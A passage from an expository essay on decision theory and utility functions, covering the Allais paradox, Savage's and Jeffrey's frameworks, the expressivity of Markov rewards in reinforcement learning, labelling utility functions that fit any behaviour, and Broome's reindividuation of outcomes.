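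The commenter who was wrong about the range also made a better objection. The theorem assumes a complete preference ordering, so citing it to show that humans have utility functions begs the question. Lotteries strengthen this objection, because we can't tell from a record of Nadia going to the museum whether she would have preferred a 60% chance of the beach. An observer who treats w as her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is claiming that she would choose the museum over any chance of the beach, however high. A function that gives the museum 1, the beach 0.95 and the cinema 0 fits the same visit, but it implies that she would prefer the beach for certain to a 90% chance of the museum and a 10% chance of the cinema, whereas w implies the opposite.

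Schwarz sees little hope of determining utilities from actual choices alone, because the method relies on choices that most people never face. Offering people those choices may not help, because the offer can change what they believe. Suppose someone wants peace in Syria and also wants to be able to play the piano. To compare the two, we would have to offer her a choice between peace in Syria and a lottery that yields either peace in Syria or the ability to play the piano. If she took the offer seriously, she would conclude that at least one of her wishes would come true. Her choice would reflect that new belief, so it might not match the preferences she had before.

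### The Allais choices

Even when we do have an agent's preferences over lotteries, there may be no expected-utility function that represents them. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais presented a pair of choices that show this. Imagine that someone draws one ticket at random from a hundred:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
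| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A gives them a million for certain. Many of the same people prefer D to C because a 10% chance of five million seems much better than an 11% chance of one million.

Suppose some function u on sums of money represented both preferences. Writing the sums in millions, the preference for A over B requires

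u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

The preference for D over C requires

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

This contradicts the result for A and B, whatever the values of u(0), u(1) and u(5).

The two choices differ only in tickets 12 to 100, which pay the same within each pair. On the remaining tickets A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well. This can also be shown geometrically. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that when there are three prizes, the axioms make the agent's indifference curves straight and parallel. If the chance of $1 million is plotted horizontally and the chance of $5 million vertically, going from A to B and going from C to D both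 mean moving 0.11 to the left and 0.10 up. Because the lines are parallel, the agent can't consider that move worse in one place and better in another.

Allais's example shows that people who make the Allais choices have no utility function over money whose expected value they maximise. They may still have an ordinal utility function over the lotteries. Someone who ranks the lotteries A, B, D, C can give them the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1. So the example doesn't show that such people have no utility function at all, as another participant in the LessWrong thread suggested.

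Allais did not think these preferences were irrational. One can also reconcile them with the axioms by counting the regret of turning down a certain million as part of the outcome, though the outcomes are then no longer just sums of money. A defender of independence might ask the person to suppose she has learned that her ticket is one of the first eleven. In both pairs, she would then be choosing between a certain $1 million and a ten in eleven chance of $5 million. Either choice would conflict with one of her original preferences.

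### Infinite lotteries

The calibration method used a best and a worst outcome, which always exist if there are finitely many outcomes. Denti proves the theorem without assuming that either exists, by measuring utilities within larger and larger ranges and checking that the results agree. So utilities can grow without limit, as long as each lottery has only finitely many prizes.

Ranking lotteries by expected utility can violate independence and continuity if utilities are unbounded and a lottery can have infinitely many prizes. Suppose a lottery S gives a prize with utility 2 with probability 1/2, utility 4 with probability 1/4, utility 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. An equal mixture of S and nothing also has infinite expected utility, so the formula ranks S and the mixture equally. But independence requires an agent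 who prefers S to nothing to prefer S to the mixture too. Continuity fails because any chance of S, however small, has higher expected utility than any single prize. If a lottery also includes losses that grow in the same way, its expected utility may be undefined.

Decision theorists can avoid these problems by considering only lotteries with finitely many prizes or by requiring u to be bounded. A function that takes only the values 0 and 1 is bounded, so its expected value is finite even when a lottery has infinitely many prizes.

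## What a utility function is defined over

The LessWrong commenter who counted any map from world-states to numbers as a utility function assumed that utilities attach to world-states. The representation theorems require a set of things to rank, but those things could be moments, whole lives or sentences. The choice matters because if an agent cares about something that the members of the set leave out, no function on that set can represent her preferences.

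### Moments and histories

Suppose that on Friday Nadia promises to meet her sister the next day, either at the museum or at the beach, and on Saturday she goes to one of the two. She cares only about keeping her word. There are four possible histories, where a history is the full sequence of what happens and what she does:

| Friday | Saturday | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promises the museum | Goes to the museum | 1 |
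| Promises the museum | Goes to the beach | 0 |
| Promises the beach | Goes to the museum | 0 |
| Promises the beach | Goes to the beach | 1 |

Suppose also that by Saturday afternoon both sisters have forgotten the promise and no other trace of it remains. The world-state with Nadia at the museum is then the same whichever place she promised. A function on world-states assigns it a single number, but Nadia ranks the two histories differently, so no function on Saturday's world-states represents her preferences.

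Adding a score for Friday's state to the score for Saturday's doesn't solve the problem. Friday's score is the same in the first two rows, so the first can rank above the second only if being at the museum on Saturday scores higher than being at the beach. But for the fourth row to rank above the third, being at the museum must score lower. A function on histories avoids this conflict because it can give each row any number.

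Real promises usually leave traces, such as a memory or a text message, and a function on world-states could depend on those. But a function that depended only on the text message would give the wrong result if Nadia deleted it. If the laws of physics allowed someone to work out the past from an exact description of the present, some trace would always remain. But evaluating the function would then require working out what happened on Friday from the positions of atoms on Saturday, which effectively makes it a function on histories.

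Histories are a more general domain than states, since a function on histories can ignore everything except the last state. But there are far more histories than states. With two options a day, there are over a billion possible thirty-day histories. This generality makes it easy to fit a function on histories after the fact, for example by assigning 1 to the history the agent actually followed and 0 to every other.

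### Savage's outcomes

The statistician Leonard Savage attached utilities to outcomes in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his framework, a state of nature is one possibility for whatever the agent is uncertain about and can't control, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

Suppose Nadia wakes up on Saturday knowing that she made a promise but not which one:

| Act | She promised the museum | She promised the beach |
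| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the museum | Keeps her word | Breaks her word |
| Go to the beach | Breaks her word | Keeps her word |

The expected utility of an act f is

U(f) = Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. If Nadia is 80% sure that she promised the museum, going there has an expected utility of 0.8 and going to the beach has 0.2.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as given, but Savage derived probabilities from preferences, along with utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than if it lands tails. If she doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands, she must think heads more likely. Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms determine a unique probability function on the states and a utility function on the outcomes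 that is unique up to positive affine transformations.

One of these axioms, state neutrality, requires that if the agent prefers outcome X to outcome Y, she also prefers X to Y given any state or set of states she thinks possible. The outcomes "Nadia is at the museum" and "Nadia is at the beach" would violate this, because Nadia's preference between them depends on what she promised. The outcomes in the table are therefore about keeping and breaking her word. One could also keep the outings and add the details that matter, as with Hausman's beer on a hot afternoon.

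More detailed outcomes cause a different problem. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, which the philosopher John Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. If one outcome is "Nadia goes to the museum, as promised", some act must produce it even in the state in which she promised the beach. Such an act is logically impossible, but Nadia would have to rank it against her real options. The vaguer outcome "Keeps her word" avoids the contradiction, but there must still be an act that has this outcome in both states, and Nadia can't choose that act while she doesn't know what she promised. In a passage that *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* quotes, the mathematician Ethan Bolker objected that it is unreasonable to ask for preferences about events that the decision maker "feels cannot occur".

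Savage's theory also needs states whose probabilities don't depend on the act. Someone deciding whether to quit smoking can't use her lifespan as the state, because quitting changes how long she is likely to live. She needs a state that quitting doesn't affect, such as how her body is disposed to react to smoke. So whoever sets up the decision table must already know which things the agent believes her acts can affect, although the theory was supposed to derive her beliefs from her preferences.

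### Jeffrey's propositions

Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that how good the swim is depends on how likely the swimmer thinks she is to get cramp. How bad cramp is depends on how likely she is to drown. It is therefore hard to find an outcome, other than a complete possible world, whose value doesn't depend on beliefs about what might follow.

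The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, which he published in 1965 and Bolker axiomatised, does without such outcomes. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and every proposition that the agent thinks possible has both a probability and a desirability. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of "A or B" is thus the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is. Here are some made-up numbers for the swim:

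| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She swims and gets no cramp | 0.38 | 10 |
| She swims and gets cramp | 0.02 | −10 |
| She swims | 0.40 | (3.8 − 0.2) / 0.40 = 9 |

The −10 is itself an average. It might combine a 0.001 probability of drowning, with a desirability of −200, and a 0.019 probability of getting cramp and surviving, with a desirability of 0. Calculating the swim's desirability from all three possibilities also gives 9.

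Bolker's theorem assumes that every possible proposition can be split into more specific ones, for example by adding how a further coin would land. A fully specified world would be a proposition that can't be split, so the theory contains no such worlds and no utilities for them. It only requires the desirability of each proposition to be the average of the desirabilities of its parts, weighted by probability, however one divides it. Similarly, the density of a rock is the average of the densities of its two halves, weighted by volume, and we can measure all three without assigning a density to any point in the rock.

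If someone has probabilities and utilities for individual worlds, the desirability of a proposition with positive probability is the average utility of the worlds where it is true, weighted by their probabilities. Jeffrey's theory lets us start with desirabilities instead, so "Nadia keeps her word" can have a desirability without anyone listing the worlds in which she does.

Bolker's theorem requires preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to satisfy two further axioms, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires "A or B" to rank between A and B if one is better than the other, and level with both if they are equally good. Impartiality concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is better than both. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally likely, since otherwise C would count for more in one of the two averages.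 The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every C that is better or worse than A and B. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

Averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, because propositions keep their own probabilities when we combine them, so we don't have to imagine a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather. The Allais preferences, which violate independence, don't directly conflict with averaging. Unbounded utilities also cause less trouble, because we can't construct a lottery with infinite expected utility by assigning whatever probabilities we like to prizes. The disadvantage is that preferences constrain the utilities less than in Savage's theory, and usually don't determine a unique probability function either.

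Because acts are propositions, an agent's own act can be evidence about other things. Broome illustrates the difficulty this causes with a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who thinks much as you do. If you both act nicely, you each get 5, and if you both act nastily, you each get 1. If only one of you acts nastily, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. If there is a 90% chance that your twin does the same as you, acting nicely has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't influence your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by acting nastily. Most people conclude that you should act nastily, as Savage's theory recommends if the twin's acts are the states.

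Broome thinks this may be a good objection to Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but not as a theory of value. If you learned that you were going to act nicely, you would be right to be pleased, since your twin would probably act nicely too. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* adds that one can keep Jeffrey's propositions but choose among acts by a causal rule. The objection therefore doesn't show that utilities must attach to outcomes rather than propositions.

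### The argument against "reductive utility"

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski used Jeffrey's theory to criticise a view he called reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and her utility function assigns a number to each configuration. The function is also computable, meaning that a program can read a description of the world and, after finitely many steps, print a number as close to its utility as we like.

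One of Demski's objections is about ontology, the things a description of the world mentions. If worlds are arrangements of quarks and an agent cares about beauty, her utility function has to contain a way of detecting beauty in quarks. If physicists then discover that the world isn't made of quarks, the function no longer applies to anything. In Jeffrey's theory, she can assign a desirability directly to a proposition about beauty or tables, and treat quarks as one more thing she has beliefs about.

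The other objection uses a utility function that seems simple and is well defined, but that no program can compute. An agent's utility is 10 if she ever presses a button and −10 if she never does. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day on which she presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that reads 0000… can never stop and print −10, because a 1 might still come later.

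Demski replies that the agent doesn't need to evaluate whole worlds. She only needs a probability that she will ever press the button, which she can update each day. For example, she might start with a 1/2 chance of never pressing it, a 1/4 chance of pressing it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on:

| Days without a press | Probability that she ever presses it | Desirability of her situation |
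| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Each of these numbers is easy to compute. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so she should press it at once.

In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, accepted that the ontology problem is real but argued that Jeffrey's theory offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution, she argued, would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change their desirabilities. She also denied that solving the problem requires giving up utility functions. In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an agent's hypotheses are about both physical states and computations, and different hypotheses can describe physical states in different terms. A mathematical operation then determines which computations the physical universe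 runs under each hypothesis. Kosoy concedes that this approach has drawbacks. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) instead extends Jeffrey's theory with an operation that refines how an agent represents a decision problem.

Kosoy was also unconvinced that we need uncomputable utilities, since nobody yet fully understands agents with computable ones. She showed that Demski's solution to the button problem doesn't always work. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can compute the probability of every finite sequence of days. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, an uncomputable number. The desirability of the initial situation is therefore uncomputable too.

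Changing the function's domain can also avoid the uncomputability. If the only outcomes are "pressed at some point" and "never pressed", a function that gives them 10 and −10 is trivial to compute. All the difficulty is then in the probabilities, where Kosoy's example shows it can be just as serious.

Demski later wrote that he had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration" and could have made his points about beliefs, utilities and computability separately. His argument shows that an agent could have coherent preferences without being able to compute a function on worlds, or even having a complete world in mind. It doesn't show that such functions aren't utility functions.

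### Rewards on single steps

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward at each step. It learns by trial and error to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The reward usually depends only on the latest state and action (a "Markov" reward).

A reward is therefore not the utility of a state. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until we know how rewards combine and which preferences the totals represent. The totals are utilities on histories, but each must be a sum of scores for single steps. As we saw with Nadia's promise, no such sum represents her preferences if Saturday's state doesn't record the promise, even if we discount Saturday's score.

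The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this by treating a task as a set of acceptable policies, where a policy assigns an action to every state. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies have the same expected total reward and every other policy has a lower expected total. They proved that some tasks have no such reward.

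In one of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. The example is Nadia's promise with the labels of one day's actions swapped. In another, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction is allowed. The direction it has been going can't be inferred from its position, so a reward can't penalise it for turning.

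Abel and colleagues also found a fast way to check whether a reward exists. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state. The task therefore becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm can solve or show to be unsolvable. They ran this check on 200 random tasks per setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward existed for some of the tasks, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

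The result depends on what counts as a task. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if the goal is just to follow one policy, a reward of 1 for the action it prescribes and −1 for any other is enough. The difficulty arises when a reward has to rank several policies correctly.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They started with preferences over lotteries whose prizes are finite histories. If these satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, there is a utility function u on histories, and one can always turn it into rewards by paying the agent the change in u at each step. But such a reward may depend on the whole history. A reward that depends only on the latest step exists exactly when preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.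 In terms of utilities, it says that for any first step t and any continuations A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. So the first step can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. Nadia's preferences violate the axiom. After a promise to go to the museum, the museum is better than the beach, so u(museum) − u(beach) would have to be positive. After a promise to go to the beach, it would have to be negative.

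The simplest remedy is to include the promise in Saturday's state. Alternatively, the reward can depend on earlier events. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes "reward machines", which move between a finite number of internal states and give rewards that depend on those states. A machine with one internal state for each of Nadia's promises could reward her correctly on Saturday.

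Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, considered two rewards on single steps that rank all infinite histories in the same way. They proved that if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, the totals from one reward must be a positive affine transformation of the totals from the other, whereas ordinal utilities allow any increasing transformation. Suppose someone wants a program to prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. In expected utility theory, she could replace each total with its square root, making the guaranteed 5 worth about 2.2 and the gamble about 1.7. But no reward on single steps produces these square roots as its totals across all histories, though one may in a particular environment where few histories can occur.

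Combining several rewards into one is similarly restrictive. Skalse and Abate showed that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several others only if it is a weighted sum of them. Except in trivial cases, this rules out giving one reward strict priority over another, or judging a policy by whichever reward it does worst on. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must exclude goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. Nadia's unranked cars would be an example. Keeping the rewards separate is less restrictive. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, every set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional reward that singles it out.

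Some goals cannot be expressed by any function on histories. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing a robot to always be able to return to where it started. A history records whether the robot returned, but not whether it could have. Suppose the robot enters a room and stays there. If the door locks behind it in one building but not in another, the same history violates the instruction in the first building and satisfies it in the second. Someone who knows the building can list the rooms with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them, but the list may be wrong in another building. In Jeffrey's theory, "the robot can return" is a proposition, so it can have its own desirability.

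Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, including Markov rewards and arbitrary functions from histories to numbers. They found that the most expressive ones can rank policies in every way the others can, but there is probably no practical method for optimising them in general.

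## Utility functions that fit any behaviour

A function on histories can assign any number to any sequence of events, so for any agent we can write down a utility function that the agent maximises. The construction takes only a line or two of mathematics, and people have drawn very different conclusions from it.

### Labelling a policy

The AI researcher Daniel Dewey used the trick in a draft of his conference paper *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011). In the paper, he compared agents that maximise a reward signal with agents that maximise a utility function on histories of actions and observations. He argued that reward maximisers share a characteristic pattern of behaviour. In the draft, he explained that utility maximisers share no such pattern, because every agent is a utility maximiser.

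The proof starts with the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action after every possible history. A history has utility 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise. No history has a utility above 1, and an agent that follows the policy gets 1 whatever it observes, so it maximises expected utility in every environment. The passage seems to be missing from a later version of the paper.

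In 2018 Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, gave a version that scores each step separately:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total is the sum of its scores. Both versions are labelling utility functions, since each labels what the agent does as 1 and everything else as 0.

Suppose a toy robot sees a red or green light on each turn and either beeps or stays silent. Its program is to beep whenever the light has changed since the previous turn, and to stay silent otherwise. If the light is red on turn 1 and green on turn 2, the possible histories score as follows:

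| Turn 1 (red) | Turn 2 (green) | Dewey's utility | Shah's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | Beep | 1 | 2 |
| Silent | Silent | 0 | 1 |
| Beep | Beep | 0 | 1 |
| Beep | Silent | 0 | 0 |

The robot produces the first row, which has the highest number in both columns. If the light had stayed red, staying silent twice would have had the highest number in both. The two functions represent different preferences, because Dewey's gives the last three rows the same number and Shah's doesn't, but the same behaviour maximises both.

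The trick relies on histories, because a labelling function on histories can make the robot's behaviour the only optimal one. On world-states, the only function guaranteed to fit any behaviour is a constant one, which gives every state the same number. Every possible behaviour maximises a constant function, so it doesn't distinguish the robot's behaviour from any other.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already used a similar construction to reach an optimistic conclusion. It takes the set H of all histories in which an AI system behaves as its user intends, and gives the system a reward every few steps if and only if its history is in H. So if H isn't empty, some reward function leads to acceptable behaviour. The paper leaves open whether a learned model could represent such a reward and whether people could teach it with a reasonable amount of feedback.

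Shah concluded that maximising expected utility for some utility function doesn't show that an agent has goals, because even a robot that only twitches does so for some utility function on histories.

### Episodes of different lengths

A researcher who co-wrote the reward-modelling paper pointed out a flaw in Shah's version. If an agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, it may be able to raise its total by departing from its policy once and collecting more points later.

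Suppose another robot is programmed to switch itself off on turn 1 and, if it is still on after that, to beep every turn until its battery runs out at the end of turn 10. Switching off on turn 1 scores 1 and ends the episode. Staying on scores 0 on turn 1, but the robot can then score 1 for each of nine beeps, for a total of 9. So by following its program, the robot doesn't maximise the function that was supposed to fit its behaviour.

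Making every turn score 0 from the first departure onwards repairs the function. The nine beeps then score 0, so switching off is best. The repair works for any policy. Until the first departure, an agent that departs has the same score as one that follows the policy. On that turn the follower gets 1, while the other agent gets 0 then and on every later turn. Dewey's version doesn't need the repair, because a single wrong action gives the whole history a utility of 0.

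After a departure, the repaired function gives every action the same score, so it no longer fits what the program prescribes there. For example, if a fault keeps the robot on after turn 1, its program makes it beep, but the repaired function ranks silence just as high.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses a scoring rule that avoids both problems. Any action the policy might take scores 0, and any other action scores −1. The highest total is 0 however long the episode lasts, so prolonging it gains nothing. If a fault prolongs it, beeping still scores higher than silence. The paper's policies depend only on the current state, but the rule also works for other policies if we treat the whole history as the state.

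Shah replied that he had assumed episodes never end, in which case either version works. The scores then need a discount factor, because without one an agent that follows its policy for ever and an agent that departs from it once both get an infinite total. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the policy from the start is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and any departure reduces the total.

The flaw also bears on another commenter's worry that the twitching robot, if it maximises twitching, might gather resources to make sure it never breaks down. Shah answered that motors wired to a random number generator wouldn't do this. He was right about the robot, but an agent that planned to maximise his original sum might well start by fetching spare parts, if that gave it more turns in which to twitch. Both functions reward twitching, but only the repaired one fits a robot that just twitches,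 because under it fetching spare parts is a departure that rules out any further score.

The converse of Dewey's claim is false, since some functions on histories have no policy that maximises them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points this out for functions that assign utilities to both finite and infinite histories. For example, suppose a robot gets utility n/(n + 1) if it switches off on turn n, and 0 if it never switches off. Waiting one more turn before switching off is always better, but waiting for ever is worst, so no policy maximises this function. The paper therefore requires utility functions to be continuous in a certain sense. The example violates this because the utility approaches 1 as the robot waits longer, but is 0 if it waits for ever.

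### Policies that involve chance

Shah's formula doesn't cover policies that randomise. Suppose a robot goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. One commenter suggested weighting its preferences between the options. If this means using each action's probability as its utility, the robot doesn't maximise the resulting function. Its average utility is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but it could get 0.7 by always going left.

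We could instead assign a utility of 0 to going left or right and −1 to jumping. The robot's policy is then optimal, but so is always going left, or choosing between left and right with a fair coin. No other utilities would make the robot's policy the only optimal one. The expected utility of a randomised choice is an average of the utilities of the actions it might produce, so it can equal the highest of them only if they are all equal. Any other mixture of left and right is then just as good. As Skalse and Abate note, no reward on single steps can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

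So a labelling function can fit a randomised policy but can't single it out. The robot's labelling function, for example, leaves out the 70:30 split. Adding the source of the randomness to the history recovers it. If the robot sees a random digit before each move and goes left on 0 to 6 and right on 7 to 9, its policy is deterministic, and a labelling function can make that policy the only optimal one.

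A reward that makes one policy best may not rank the others correctly, even if all the policies are deterministic. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes an environment with two states and two actions, which gives four deterministic policies. There are 24 ways to rank the four without ties, but rewards on single steps can produce only 12 of them. So if an observer knew how an agent ranked the policies it didn't follow, they might find that no reward on single steps fitted the whole ranking.

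### The Texas Sharpshooter

In a 2011 exchange on LessWrong, one commenter cited Dewey's proof to show that humans, like any computable agent, have utility functions. Another replied that this was true only in a trivial sense and called the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the joke about a Texan who shoots at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. The critic argued that the function can be calculated only in hindsight, so it can't help the agent choose or help an observer predict the agent's choices.

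The charge of hindsight is fair if the labels come from a record of behaviour. Suppose someone watches the beeping robot for two turns, sees it stay silent at red and then beep at green, and gives that history a 1. If the light stays green on turn 3, the observer can't tell whether beeping or silence should get the 1, because the record fits both a robot that beeps whenever the light is green and one that beeps only when the light changes.

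The charge is wrong about Dewey's function, which comes from the policy. Anyone who has the robot's program can calculate the function for histories that haven't happened yet, and can predict that the robot will be silent on turn 3. But they could get the same prediction by running the program, without mentioning utility.

Dewey's utility maximiser has to simulate the original agent, see which action it takes, label that action with a 1 and then perform it. The critic also called this label "a uselessly spinning cog". The defender answered that a utility maximiser is something that assigns utilities to its possible actions and takes the one with the highest utility, so without the label there would be no utility maximiser and the proof would fail.

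Whether the labels affect behaviour depends on how one builds the maximiser. If it scores every action and takes the one with the highest score, swapping the 1s and 0s would change what it does. But nobody can work out a score without first working out what the agent would do. In a chess program, by contrast, a programmer can make bishops worth more and leave the program to find the moves that follow, without knowing any of them in advance. To change the beeping robot's behaviour by changing its labels, the programmer would have to decide what it should do after every history, which amounts to writing a new program.

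The defender said that the utility-maximising model does whatever the agent does in the same environment. This is correct, so the function is a good model of behaviour, but it is a poor guide to what the agent wants, partly because it leaves no role for beliefs. When Nadia went to the museum, she wanted to go to the beach but thought that no trains were running. A labelling function for her policy gives the museum a 1 and the beach a 0 on that Saturday. The museum then has the higher expected utility whatever probability she assigns to the trains running, so her mistake plays no part in explaining her choice. If she had seen the correct timetable, her policy would have taken her to the beach, and the model would have matched it because the labels change with the history. The model would therefore represent her different choice as a difference in utilities, rather than as the result of learning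 how to get what she wanted all along.

Dewey's proof shows that any behaviour can be described as maximising utility on histories. It doesn't show that humans have utility functions in any sense that distinguishes them from a twitching robot, because it applies equally to both. Some people hope to exclude labelling functions by requiring utility functions to be simple. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* replies that coherence arguments concern utility over something specific, such as final states, rather than over anything at all.

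### Splitting outcomes

In another LessWrong discussion of Dewey's draft, a commenter described a machine that seemed to be a counterexample. Offered two options at a time, the machine chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices form a cycle, so no utilities for A, B and C fit them.

The defender replied that a utility function can depend on what the agent has observed and remembers. For example, somebody who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may prefer jam next time. The commenter had already seen that such a function would fit the machine's behaviour. If "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are separate outcomes, we can assign 1 to each combination of offer and choice that the machine produces, and 0 to the others. The commenter objected that this just writes the machine's decision procedure into its utility function.

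Philosophers had been arguing about the same manoeuvre for some time, using an example from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem intransitive, but he can explain them. As Filipović (2024) describes the case in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sightseeing bores Maurice and mountaineering frightens him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. He considers choosing Rome over mountaineering cultured rather than cowardly.

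If cowardice matters to Maurice, staying at home is not the same outcome in both of the choices where it appears. Splitting it in two removes the cycle:

| Offer | What he takes | What he refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home or Rome | Home, having refused Rome (4) | Rome (3) |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome (3) | Mountaineering (2) |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering (2) | Home, having refused mountaineering (1) |

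The numbers in brackets are ordinal utilities, and in every row Maurice takes the option with the higher number. His explanation is plausible, and redescribing options this way often just corrects the original description. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) cites a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, the guest takes the small one out of politeness, because the host gets whatever is left. Describing the outcomes only by the fruit would leave out the politeness.

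But the same redescription works without any such explanation. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", we can rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom. Herb's preferences are then transitive, but they seem no more sensible than before.

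This works for every cycle of three options. Longer cycles and larger collections of choices may require more splitting, but we can always label each option with the whole offer it came from. No outcome then appears in more than one offer, so choices from different offers can't conflict. If we assign 1 to the option the agent took from each offer and 0 to the options she refused, we have a labelling function again, with the offer as the history and the choice as the action.

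### Broome's conclusion and two replies

Broome concluded that transitivity is an empty requirement unless something limits how we may redescribe outcomes. He used this conclusion against moderate Humeans, who hold that no preference is irrational in itself but that preferences can be irrational in combination. Their view goes back to David Hume, who wrote that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratch on his finger without being unreasonable. If redescription can make any combination of preferences consistent, moderate Humeans cannot call any combination irrational.

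To prevent that, Broome suggested distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we like but require the agent to be indifferent between those that don't differ in such a way. Broome regarded these as essentially the same condition. Maurice meets it if staying at home really would be cowardly, because cowardice makes an outcome worse. But a moderate Humean can't accept either version, since both imply that some preferences are irrational on their own. Broome concluded that a moderate Humean must either drop all rational limits on preferences between options a person could actually choose between, or stop being a Humean.

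It is hard to say which differences qualify. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly makes it rational to distinguish the outcomes, Maurice's preferences are transitive. Whether it does depends on whether the feeling makes staying at home worse, and that depends on whether he can reasonably care about what he refused. If feeling silly counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred shouldn't count too.

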